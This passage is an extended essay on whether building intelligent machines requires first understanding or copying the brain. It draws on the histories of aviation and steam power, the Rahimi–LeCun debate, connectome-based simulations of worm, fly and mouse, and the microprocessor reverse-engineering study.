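Hassabis expected that discoveries about the brain might suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. Hassabis and colleagues concluded in 2017 that if an algorithm performs poorly in a machine but neuroscientists find that the brain relies on it, more engineering effort on it would probably be worthwhile. This is reasonable but not certain, since the algorithm may work in the brain only because of the brain's hardware or its other algorithms. Hassabis and colleagues wanted to understand the top two of Marr's levels, what the brain computes and by what steps. They contrasted this with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reverse-engineer the brain's circuits in detail.

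A third version is to finish the theory before building anything. Steve Furber, a principal designer of the BBC Microcomputer and the ARM processor, defended it in a lecture to BCS, the British professional body for computing. According to the abstract, *Computers and brains* (BCS, 2015), he argued that nobody yet really understood what natural intelligence is, and that all discussion of machine intelligence is "specious" until somebody does. He therefore wanted researchers to go back to the human brain. His own contribution was SpiNNaker, a computer with a million ARM processors for modelling networks of neurons.

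Furber argued from the fact that no machine had convincingly passed Turing's test in 65 years. He blamed the lack of a theory of natural intelligence, but too little computing power and too few examples to learn from would have explained the failure just as well. Language models have since passed the test without any new theory of natural intelligence, which favours the second explanation. According to the abstract, Turing believed that a machine would need only more memory, but he wrote in his 1950 paper that the problem was mainly one of programming.

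Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot pocket computer, had made a similar demand a decade earlier. In 1981 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rejected his application for graduate study, after people in its AI laboratory told him that nobody needed to study brains to build intelligent machines. Hawkins and Blakeslee replied in *On Intelligence* (2004) that people should first understand the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and could then build intelligent machines, "but not before".

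Hawkins thought the biggest mistake in the field was to define intelligence by intelligent behaviour, and he blamed Turing's test for it. A person who reads a story in silence understands it without doing anything, though questions afterwards may reveal that understanding. Hawkins proposed that the neocortex stores a model of the world in memory and uses it to predict what will happen next, so understanding is a matter of how the brain remembers and predicts. The silent reader is a good counterexample to the view that understanding consists of behaviour, but it does not show that behaviour is bad evidence of understanding, since the obvious way to find out whether the reader understood is still to ask.

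Bob Colwell, a former chief architect of several of Intel's Pentium processors, reviewed the book in IEEE Computer in January 2005. He agreed with Hawkins about Turing's test, which he had come to find "banal and useless", and he liked the theory of the neocortex. But he felt the book was missing a chapter between the theory and the intelligent machines Hawkins expected to follow from it. Marr had encountered the same gap with his theory of the cerebellum.

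The neuroscientist Christof Koch and Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision and learning at MIT, asked for much less in *A Science of Intelligence* (2015). They thought "What is intelligence?" has too many answers to be a good question, and proposed asking what human intelligence is. They would show a machine a picture and ask what the people in it are doing, whether they are friends, and what will happen next. They called these Turing++ questions. The machine would have to answer as people do, and researchers would also have to understand the algorithms and circuits the brain uses for the task. The second requirement was meant to rule out a machine that simply looks up its answers in a giant table. Koch and Poggio wanted a science of human intelligence to complement the engineering, and did not ask engineers to wait.

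### Which features to copy

A brain has folds, two halves, a blood supply, electrical rhythms and tens of billions of neurons. Someone who copies selectively has to decide which of these matter for intelligence, and it is hard to see how they could without some theory of intelligence. But according to premise 3, nobody has one. So people who want to borrow from the brain because they lack a theory seem to need one to choose what to borrow.

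They have chosen different features. Hawkins and Blakeslee listed three essentials: input that changes over time, feedback, and the neocortex's repeating hierarchy. They included feedback partly because, for each fibre that runs from the thalamus up to the neocortex, about ten run back. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a plan for AI and robotics based on Hawkins's later theory, centres on learning through movement and sensation. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, thought the brain's secret lay in its reward functions, which determine what it learns to pursue, and not in its architecture. He said so in a December 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

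Builders can answer that they don't need to know in advance which features of the brain matter. They can copy a feature, see whether the machine improves, and keep it or drop it. This is a fair answer, but it means that the trials guide the search and the brain only supplies ideas to test. An engineer with no interest in brains works in much the same way, using ideas from other sources.

Comparing brains may also shorten the list. The neuroscientist Aran Nayebi told Middlebrooks (2025), in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, that the same area in two brains of one species responds somewhat differently to the same stimulus. If two people are equally able, an exact response that only one of their brains gives can't be necessary for the ability. But a feature isn't necessary just because all brains share it, since they all have a blood supply, which a machine may well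 do without.

Copying everything would avoid the choice, but the amount of detail is enormous. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist who also contributed to the Brooks and Hassabis exchange, pointed out that one synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains hundreds of different proteins, while modellers may represent it by a single line of code. No one then knew the circuitry of any brain region well enough to reproduce it. Even an emulator has to leave out detail below some level, whether that level is neurons, proteins or atoms. Hawkins accepted that a perfect simulation of a brain would be intelligent, but denied that anyone could make one without first understanding what the brain does.

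A supporter of copying the brain first could reply that a coarse copy has enough detail if it acts like the original, and needs more if it doesn't. This test requires no theory of intelligence, but it relies on comparing behaviour, which is what Hawkins criticised Turing for.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene has defended low-level copying by arguing that the alternative is worse. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that he compares people who study the brain's high-level processes to someone trying to reverse-engineer a computer chip by watching five hand-picked programs run on it. His point has some force against Hassabis, who hoped to find the brain's algorithms without studying its hardware.

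A complete copy might also fail to teach its makers how the brain works. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives the example of ChatGPT, whose developers know every connection and weight in the network but do not deeply understand how it works. A copy would still be easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could stop it, restart it and cut its connections one at a time. The lack of an explanation may not matter to someone who only wants an intelligent machine, but it matters for the argument, which recommends copying only *until* there is a theory and so assumes that one will come.

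### Doubts about starting from the brain

In November 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), doubting that the brain was the right place to start. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't, and shown that these networks can carry out logical operations. Together with Turing's work on universal machines, this meant that for any task people can describe exactly, some network could do it. Istrail and Marcus, in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*, quote von Neumann's complaint that the result had left matters "rather worse than before". If suitable neurons can do anything, then watching what an organism does gives no clue to how its neurons do it, and only work on the cells themselves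 could show that.

But he thought that work on the brain's cells was close to hopeless. By his estimate, the brain had a million times more units than the ENIAC, and they all interacted with a system of hormones. He compared studying it with the methods of neurology to investigating the ENIAC with a fire hose. He suggested that he and Wiener turn to viruses, which reproduce themselves and might be simple enough to understand completely. For comparison, people can understand a locomotive, which he guessed has parts in the high tens of thousands.

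So von Neumann wanted to study nature first but thought the brain was the wrong part of nature to begin with. His reasoning also implies that if many different networks can produce the same behaviour, an engineer does not have to find the one in the brain. Even so, in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he said that regularities in organisms may help people plan machines, and that experience with machines may help them interpret organisms.

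In the 2012 exchange with Hassabis, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks described a circle in which Turing based his model of computation on a person working with pencil and paper, McCulloch and Pitts then modelled the brain on Turing's machine, and engineers now wanted to model machines on the brain. Brooks called this an "intellectual cul-de-sac", though he had no new model to offer. Because the circle consists of models, neuroscientists can partly escape it by recording from real neurons, which may do something no model predicted.

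Bray argued that people who want ever more intelligent machines should use copper and silicon, while people who want to reproduce the human brain should look for other materials. He gave the example of Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, whose design was not based on the brain. He also argued that because nobody can reproduce emotion, creativity or consciousness in a machine, something must be missing from the microchip. That doesn't follow, since the missing part might be the right program.

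Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, attacked premise 4 most directly. Signals travel roughly 100,000 to a million times more slowly in the brain than in a processor, and the brain makes up for this by working in parallel through a series of layers. A computer has speed and almost unlimited memory, so different methods suit it. Deep Blue examined about 200 million moves a second, and Mobileye's system learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of pictures, far more than a person needs. Part of this contrast is now out of date, because today's neural networks also have many layers and run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, though they still need far more examples than people do. Shashua agreed with Hassabis that knowing the brain's algorithms would help AI enormously. He doubted only that the best algorithms for a brain would also be the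 best for a computer.

### The argument since language models

In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins predicted that neural networks would be no more successful at creating intelligent machines than ordinary programs had been unless people first understood what the brain does. He asked why computers could not tell a cat from a dog or master language as a three-year-old does. Neural networks now tell cats from dogs easily and use language fluently, and their developers did not wait for a theory of the neocortex.

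Hawkins was more accurate about prediction. tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026) points out that developers now train language models to predict the next token, and concludes that he was right about what the brain does but almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine to do it. This agreement doesn't show that engineers needed to study the brain to arrive at the idea of prediction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already using guesses at the next letter around 1950 to measure how predictable English is.

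A defender could say that language models are not truly intelligent, so nobody has yet built an intelligent machine without a theory of the brain. To avoid assuming the conclusion, the defender needs a standard of intelligence that does not simply require a machine to work like a brain. Nayebi's update to the Turing test also checks whether a machine's internal representations match an animal's. That is a reasonable test of whether a machine is a good model of a brain, but it would not give the defender the standard this argument needs.

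Recent advocates mostly make a more modest claim. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a January 2026 paper, starts from the idea that brains and language models must follow the same general principles of intelligence. An April 2026 roadmap with the same title, based on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025, names three weaknesses of current AI: it copes poorly with the physical world, its learning makes it brittle, and it uses too much energy and data. The roadmap proposes remedies from neuroscience, such as designing a robot's body and controller together, or using circuits that are active only when something happens. Investors have backed a similar idea. According to TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, the founders of Flapping Airplanes, a new laboratory, raised $180 million to build models that learn from far less data, and call their approach brain-inspired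 but not brain-constrained.

These claims are easier to test than Furber's or Hawkins's, because anyone can measure how much energy and data a system uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that a much more efficient design exists. This doesn't show that copying the brain is the quickest way to such a design, and engineers may get there by improving their chips and training methods instead.

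## Whether flight and steam power waited for theory

People on both sides of the argument about copying the brain cite older machines, especially aeroplanes. Rodney Brooks wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* that he hears two different arguments from the history of flight about equally often. The familiar one is that inventors succeeded in building aeroplanes when they stopped copying birds, so AI researchers can stop copying people.

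In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a careful version of the comparison with flight to argue that imitating humans is the wrong goal for AI. They granted that it made sense at first to copy as much of a bird as possible and find out which parts mattered, because nobody knew how birds flew. For all anyone knew, the beak was critical for stability. But Hayes and Ford held that progress came only when inventors stopped imitating birds and set themselves functional goals. In their account, the Wright brothers separated the problems of power, lift and control and solved them one at a time. Hayes and Ford added that nobody discovered the airfoil, the curved cross-section that gives a wing its lift, by looking at nature. Experimenters found it with artificial wings, and only then could people recognise it in a gull. Ford (2019) was still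 making the comparison.

### What the Wrights took from birds

The claim about the airfoil is hard to reconcile with the work of Otto Lilienthal, the German engineer whose data the Wrights started from. According to *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020), he began by studying the wings of birds, especially storks, then built replicas and measured their lift. He spent nearly twenty years on this before publishing. He then made about two thousand glides, and died after a fall in 1896.

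Lilienthal's death prompted Wilbur Wright to reread a book on animal mechanism that he had already read several times. In a lecture to engineers, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), he said that people who watch a bird suppose it thinks only about flapping, when most of its effort goes into keeping its balance. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his weight. In a letter of May 1900 to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur wrote that buzzards seemed to recover from a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built a glider whose wings the pilot could twist, and found that this worked much better than shifting the pilot's weight.

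The Wright brothers copied something from birds, but they left out the flapping, the feathers and, at first, the tail. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* uses their interest in birds to argue that AI researchers need neuroscience, and quotes the DeepMind researcher David Pfau's remark that the Wrights "were obsessed with understanding how birds flew". But watching buzzards gave them only a guess about control, and they accepted it because it worked on a kite.

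### Correcting the lift equation

The Wrights also had a formula. As NASA explains, engineers in 1900 calculated lift as

*L* = *k* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *A* × *c*

where *L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the speed of the air in miles per hour and *A* the area of the wing in square feet. The number *k*, Smeaton's coefficient, is the force on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air head-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient *c* compares the lift of a wing with the force on such a plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took *c* from Lilienthal's table. The accepted *k* was 0.005, a figure that the English engineer John Smeaton had worked out for windmills and that engineers had trusted for almost 150 years, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

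The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. At an angle of 3 degrees Lilienthal's table gave *c* = 0.545, so in a wind of 17 miles per hour the lift should have been

0.005 × 17<sup>2</sup> × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds,

just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240. On the beach at Kitty Hawk such a wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed about 100 pounds. Wilbur put the real lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

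He later settled on 0.0033 for *k*, which brings the prediction down to 160 pounds. That accounts for only about half of the shortfall. Wilbur suspected other causes too, including a wind gauge that read nearly 15 percent too high and a value in Lilienthal's table nearly 50 percent above what the brothers' own tests gave. Putting these into the formula one after another gives:

| Correction, added to those above it | Predicted lift (pounds) |
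|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| *k* lowered from 0.005 to 0.0033 | 160 |
| Wind speed lowered from 17 to 14.8 mph | 121 |
| *c* lowered from 0.545 to 0.363 | 81 |

The last figure is a third of the first, which matches what Wilbur observed. The match is probably partly luck, since these were rough estimates and Wilbur also named another cause, which was that two wings stacked one above the other each lift less than a single wing.

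The glider also tended to dive. The brothers had assumed that the point where the lift acts always moves forward as the wing's angle to the wind gets smaller. Two companions at the camp suggested that at small angles it might move backward instead. The Wrights didn't believe this until they took off the upper wing, flew it as a kite, and saw it pull down on its cord in a strong wind. They flattened the curve of the wings and regained control.

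### The wind tunnel

That autumn they looked for the error in the numbers. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 6 October 1901, describes their first attempt. They mounted a curved surface and a smaller flat plate on a bicycle wheel, laid the wheel flat on the front of a bicycle, and rode. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5 degrees to the wind, but they balanced at 18 degrees. They then put a small vane in a square trough with a fan blowing through it and got more exact results.

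For the proper tunnel, the brothers built a balance that measured *c* directly. The lift on a model wing swung a linkage to one side until the wind's force on small flat plates held it, and they read the ratio of the two forces from the angle. Because the wing and the plates stood in the same wind, *k* and *V* cancelled out, so they did not need to know either. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that they tried over 200 wing shapes and then studied 57 closely, using models of sheet steel built up with wax.

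The results partly supported Lilienthal's figures. NASA notes that they were right for his own wings, which were fairly short with curved outlines, but wrong for the long, thin, rectangular wings to which other people applied them. The physicist Samuel Langley, the US Weather Bureau and the English experimenter Dines had already found values of *k* about a third below Smeaton's, so the Wrights were choosing among published values. The modern value is 0.00326.

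In 1902 the Wright brothers built a glider from their own tables, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine. They had a formula of the right form, a good table and Newton's laws, but no theory of why a curved wing lifts as much as it does. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia were working that out in the same decade. More abstract theory of moving fluids had existed since Daniel Bernoulli's work in the eighteenth century, but according to Flying magazine, nobody managed to connect it with practical flight.

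A theory of *natural* flight took longer still. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* reports that biologists in the 1990s found that the rules for fixed wings did not work for birds, and were putting birds in wind tunnels to learn more. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that engineers could depart from birds only after science had laid the foundations of aerodynamics. The Wrights did so with much less than that, and they would have had to wait most of a century for an explanation of how birds fly.

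### Steam engines before and after Carnot

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine wasted a lot of coal because each stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. James Watt noticed the waste in the 1760s while repairing a model of the engine, and measured how much steam it used. In 1769 he patented a way to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot.

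Neither man had a theory of how heat does work, but both had some knowledge to guide them. Scientists had shown in the previous century that air has weight and that one can make a vacuum. Watt learned from the chemist Joseph Black why so little steam could heat so much water. Builders also had a good measure of success, the weight of water an engine could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal. Smeaton, after whom the coefficient is named, improved Newcomen's engine by changing one dimension at a time and measuring the result.

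By 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a short book on the motive power of heat, steam engines were pumping mines, driving mills and moving ships. Carnot wrote that the theory of these engines was "very little understood" and that people still tried to improve them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether the work obtainable from heat had a limit, and whether another substance would do better than steam. APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009) describes these as the fundamental questions of the day.

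Carnot answered them with an imaginary reversible engine. It takes heat from a boiler, does work, and gives up heat to something colder, but it can also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the heat back to the boiler. If a rival engine got more work out of the same heat, it could drive Carnot's engine backwards, return all the heat to the boiler, and still have work left over, and it could go on doing this for ever. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine working between the same two temperatures can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one, and all reversible engines get the same amount, whatever substance they use.

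He reached this while thinking of heat as a fluid that runs downhill and never gets used up, which is wrong. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the argument by allowing some of the heat to turn into work. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts, Clausius used Carnot's principle to define entropy, and stated the second law of thermodynamics in terms of it. In its modern form the limit is

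greatest possible efficiency = 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub> / *T*<sub>hot</sub>

with temperatures counted from absolute zero. Between a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), no engine can turn more than 16 percent of its heat into work. With steam at 180°C (453 K) the limit rises to 31 percent.

Engineers could not have established this limit by tinkering with engines. A builder who has tried a hundred designs knows which was best, but not how far it falls short of what is possible. The formula gave engineers reason to look for hotter steam and to stop hoping for a miraculous substitute for it. They had already found by trial that high-pressure steam saved coal, so in this case the theory explained an existing success. In the 1890s, by contrast, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideal when he designed his engine, though he had to depart from it to get one that ran.

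### Alchemy at a machine-learning conference

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because its methods worked and nobody could say why. He was accepting an award at the NIPS machine-learning conference for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years before. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that he thought this was fine for photo-sharing, but not for systems that govern health care and public debate.

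Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He wrote that "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He likened Rahimi's complaint to criticising Watt for not being Carnot. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, since researchers had once dropped neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although they worked well in practice.

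That last example is his best, because it shows the harm that demanding a theory can do. The list is weaker. Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Radio did come before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alchemy is an awkward example for anyone who trusts trial and error. Alchemists discovered phosphorus and much else, but after centuries of attempts they were no closer to making gold from lead, and they could not tell from their failures that chemistry could never do it.

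Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and said that the problem was not really one of theory. He wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that others could learn from. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote with Recht, asked for controlled experiments like those physicists do, in place of "trying things until they work". The Wrights' wind tunnel tests were experiments of this kind. Rahimi and Recht gave the example of a method that trains a network faster but can leave it worse on new data, because people have adjusted their networks to suit the slower method.

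Researchers have since built far more capable systems without a theory of natural intelligence. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory, still uses networks of 8 to 1,408 adjustable numbers as hard test cases for explaining how a network works.

### How far the comparison carries over

The histories of flight and steam power are evidence against the claim that people can't build something until they have a complete theory of it or have explained how it works in nature, but they don't support building without any theory. Newcomen, Watt and the Wrights each relied on partial theories that covered what they were working on, and on measurements good enough to show when part of a theory was wrong. The full theory came later, as it did with the thermometer, and the people who developed it learned a good deal from the machines.

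Whether AI researchers can count on the same thing depends largely on measurement. Lift was harder to measure than it sounds. NASA points out that engineers chose the flat plate as their standard because they thought it would be simple, and then published values of *k* from 0.0027 to 0.005. But they all meant the same thing by lift and disagreed only about a number, and anyone on the beach could see when a glider failed to leave the ground. People who argue about whether a machine is intelligent have no agreed measure comparable to pounds of lift or bushels of coal.

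Aeronautics and AI may also have different goals. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a paper in which neuroscientists and AI researchers note that aeronautical engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. An airliner is a success although it can't land on a branch. Someone who wants a machine to do useful intellectual work can likewise accept that it lacks some human abilities, but someone who wants it to do everything a person can may have more to learn from human intelligence.

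AI also has no counterpart to Carnot's limit. Developers can tell that one model does better than another on a set of tasks, as Watt could tell that his engine burned less coal than Newcomen's. But they don't know the most that any machine could do with a given amount of data and computing power, so they can't tell whether their present methods are close to that limit or, like the engines of 1824, far below it.

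## What copying the brain has produced so far

Neuroscientists have mapped the neurons and connections in all or part of several nervous systems, and have turned some of these maps, called connectomes, into running computer models. People who want to copy the brain therefore no longer have to argue from the examples of birds and steam engines. Each model can be judged on both how well it works and how much it explains.

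### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses (where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next), 600 gap junctions (where current passes directly between cells) and 2,000 junctions with muscles.

Three decades later, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, still called the understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour "frustratingly incomplete". The map does not show how strongly each synapse acts, and some chemicals carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) notes that signals do not spread through the living worm as its anatomy predicts.

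The OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a model of 136 of the worm's neurons in a simulated body that zigzagged towards a target as real worms do. They used recordings from real worms to fill in what the map leaves out, so their result doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring.

Training can also hide a bad copy. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on the worm's connectome that drives the simulated body of a fruit fly. According to Minnick and colleagues, the body walked like a fly after the researchers trained a decoder between the network and the body to imitate real flies. The walking is therefore not evidence that a worm's brain contains instructions for walking on six legs.

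### The fruit fly

The connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a model of 127,400 neurons. They ignored each neuron's shape and kept only its voltage *v*, which follows

*τ* × d*v*/d*t* = *v*<sub>0</sub> − *v* + *g*

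Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *τ* is the time constant of 20 milliseconds that sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest, and *g* is the fading input from other neurons. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage rises above −45 millivolts. Its spike adds 0.275 millivolts per synapse to *g* in each neuron it connects to, or subtracts that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

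The synapse counts came from the connectome, and software predicted from the images which neurons were inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues chose the 0.275 so that sugar would activate the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. They took the remaining values from earlier work on flies.

They then activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 also made the fly lift it. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14 types with one false alarm. The wiring mattered, since sugar activated the proboscis neuron in all 100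 simulations with the real synaptic strengths and in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones.

Some of the model's mistakes point to what the connectome lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless something is also exciting it. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model missed one type of neuron that seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also missed a second type, which appears to depend on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

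Other modellers have used training to fill such gaps. Michigan Public (2024) reported on a model of the fly's visual system that predicts the activity of individual neurons. Its builders took the connections from the connectome and trained the network on a visual task to find the values they didn't know.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Philip Shiu had joined, connected his model to a simulated fly body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* rejected the claim. Shiu and colleagues had published an accuracy of over 90 percent for predicting one movement of the proboscis, which is very far from copying a fly.

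The most informative test came in October 2026. Minnick and colleagues used a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Their model has 172,433 neurons, 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses. They kept Shiu's values unchanged, put the network in a simulated body, and let 20 simulated flies look for 32 sources of smell spread over nine walled arenas:

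| Version | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 5.80 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The real wiring did far better than the shuffled wiring, but it does not calculate the fly's turns. A rule that the researchers wrote by hand does that by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right. The network sets the speed of the legs and supplies a number for how attractive the smell is. When the researchers removed the mushroom body and fixed that number by hand, the fly again reached every source in a smaller test arena. So the experiment shows that the wiring can make a smell attractive, but not that it can steer a fly towards it.

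The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, and only seven worked as they do in the animal. Some of the others failed because the model lacked electrical synapses or background activity. In the part of the mushroom body that responds to smells, any smell excited 68 percent of the cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its strength.

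### Mouse cortex and the human brain

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Its members had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They also trained a neural network on recordings from several mice, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and even to kinds of image absent from its training data. The network learned from the neurons' activity and did not copy their wiring, so its success is not evidence for brain emulation.

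Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand the brain, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. A Stanford project plans to spend five years collecting data to train one for the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) raises doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Emulating a human brain would be harder still, since it has more than a million times the volume of the piece of mouse cortex.

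Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, mostly with Swiss public money, to simulate a rodent's brain in detail and eventually a human one. In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons, 8 million connections and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped those connections, so the team measured a sample of neurons and used software to place copies of them and work out where they would probably connect. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it did not perform any task, so it was hard to tell whether it had captured what that tissue computes. The project ended in 2024.

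Markram also led the plan for the Human Brain Project. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the European Commission awarded it €1 billion in 2013. Its explicit aim was an accurate mathematical model of the brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested, and the project had to scale back. By the time it ended in 2023, Europe had spent about €600 million on it. It produced brain atlases, shared computing services and support for hardware such as Furber's SpiNNaker, but no simulated human brain. A large budget was a poor substitute for a human connectome, which the project never had. Because it lacked that data and gave up its original goal early, its results don't show that nobody can simulate a human brain.

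### The microprocessor experiment

Better data may not bring understanding either. Turing wrote in 1950 that he had put a short program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies it had already given. Thwaites and colleagues call this Turing's wager and argue from it that a complete mathematical description of the brain is a very long way off. They accept that predicting the replies would be easier for someone who could measure the charges inside the computer. Turing himself used the program to argue that people who fail to find laws of behaviour can't conclude that there are none.

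Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much a neuroscientist could learn about a machine with complete access to its inside. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed its circuits and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Engineers know what a transistor does, so this connectome was enough to simulate the chip and run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as the chip's behaviours and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

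They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need when it started and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

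Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed was directly involved in setting brightness. The chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of its calculations. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of these methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next, which is how engineering students learn that it works.

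A perfect copy ran the games, but complete data about it did not lead to an explanation. Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, which has many more kinds of parts and works in parallel. But most of those differences should make the brain harder to understand.

Rafael Yuste, who develops tools for recording from neurons, disputed this criticism in The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*. He thought neuroscientists still didn't understand groups of neurons because they had been unable to watch whole circuits, and he compared their situation to watching television one pixel at a time. This may be true of the brain, but Jonas and Kording could watch every transistor at once and it did not help them much.

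Krakauer and colleagues objected that nobody had been playing the games. The data covered about ten seconds in which a game started up, and Jonas and Kording tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, such as what moves on the screen and how it responds to the joystick, and then look for the parts that produce that behavior. The objection supports Marr's advice to start with what a system computes, and it counts against the hope that a detailed copy will by itself reveal what that is.

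Benster pointed out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that Jonas and Kording had damaged the chip and recorded its activity, but had never stimulated its parts. Someone who applied voltages to one transistor, then to a few, then to a small circuit could work out the chip's logic step by step. This would probably work for a chip, but Benster admitted that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in the same way.

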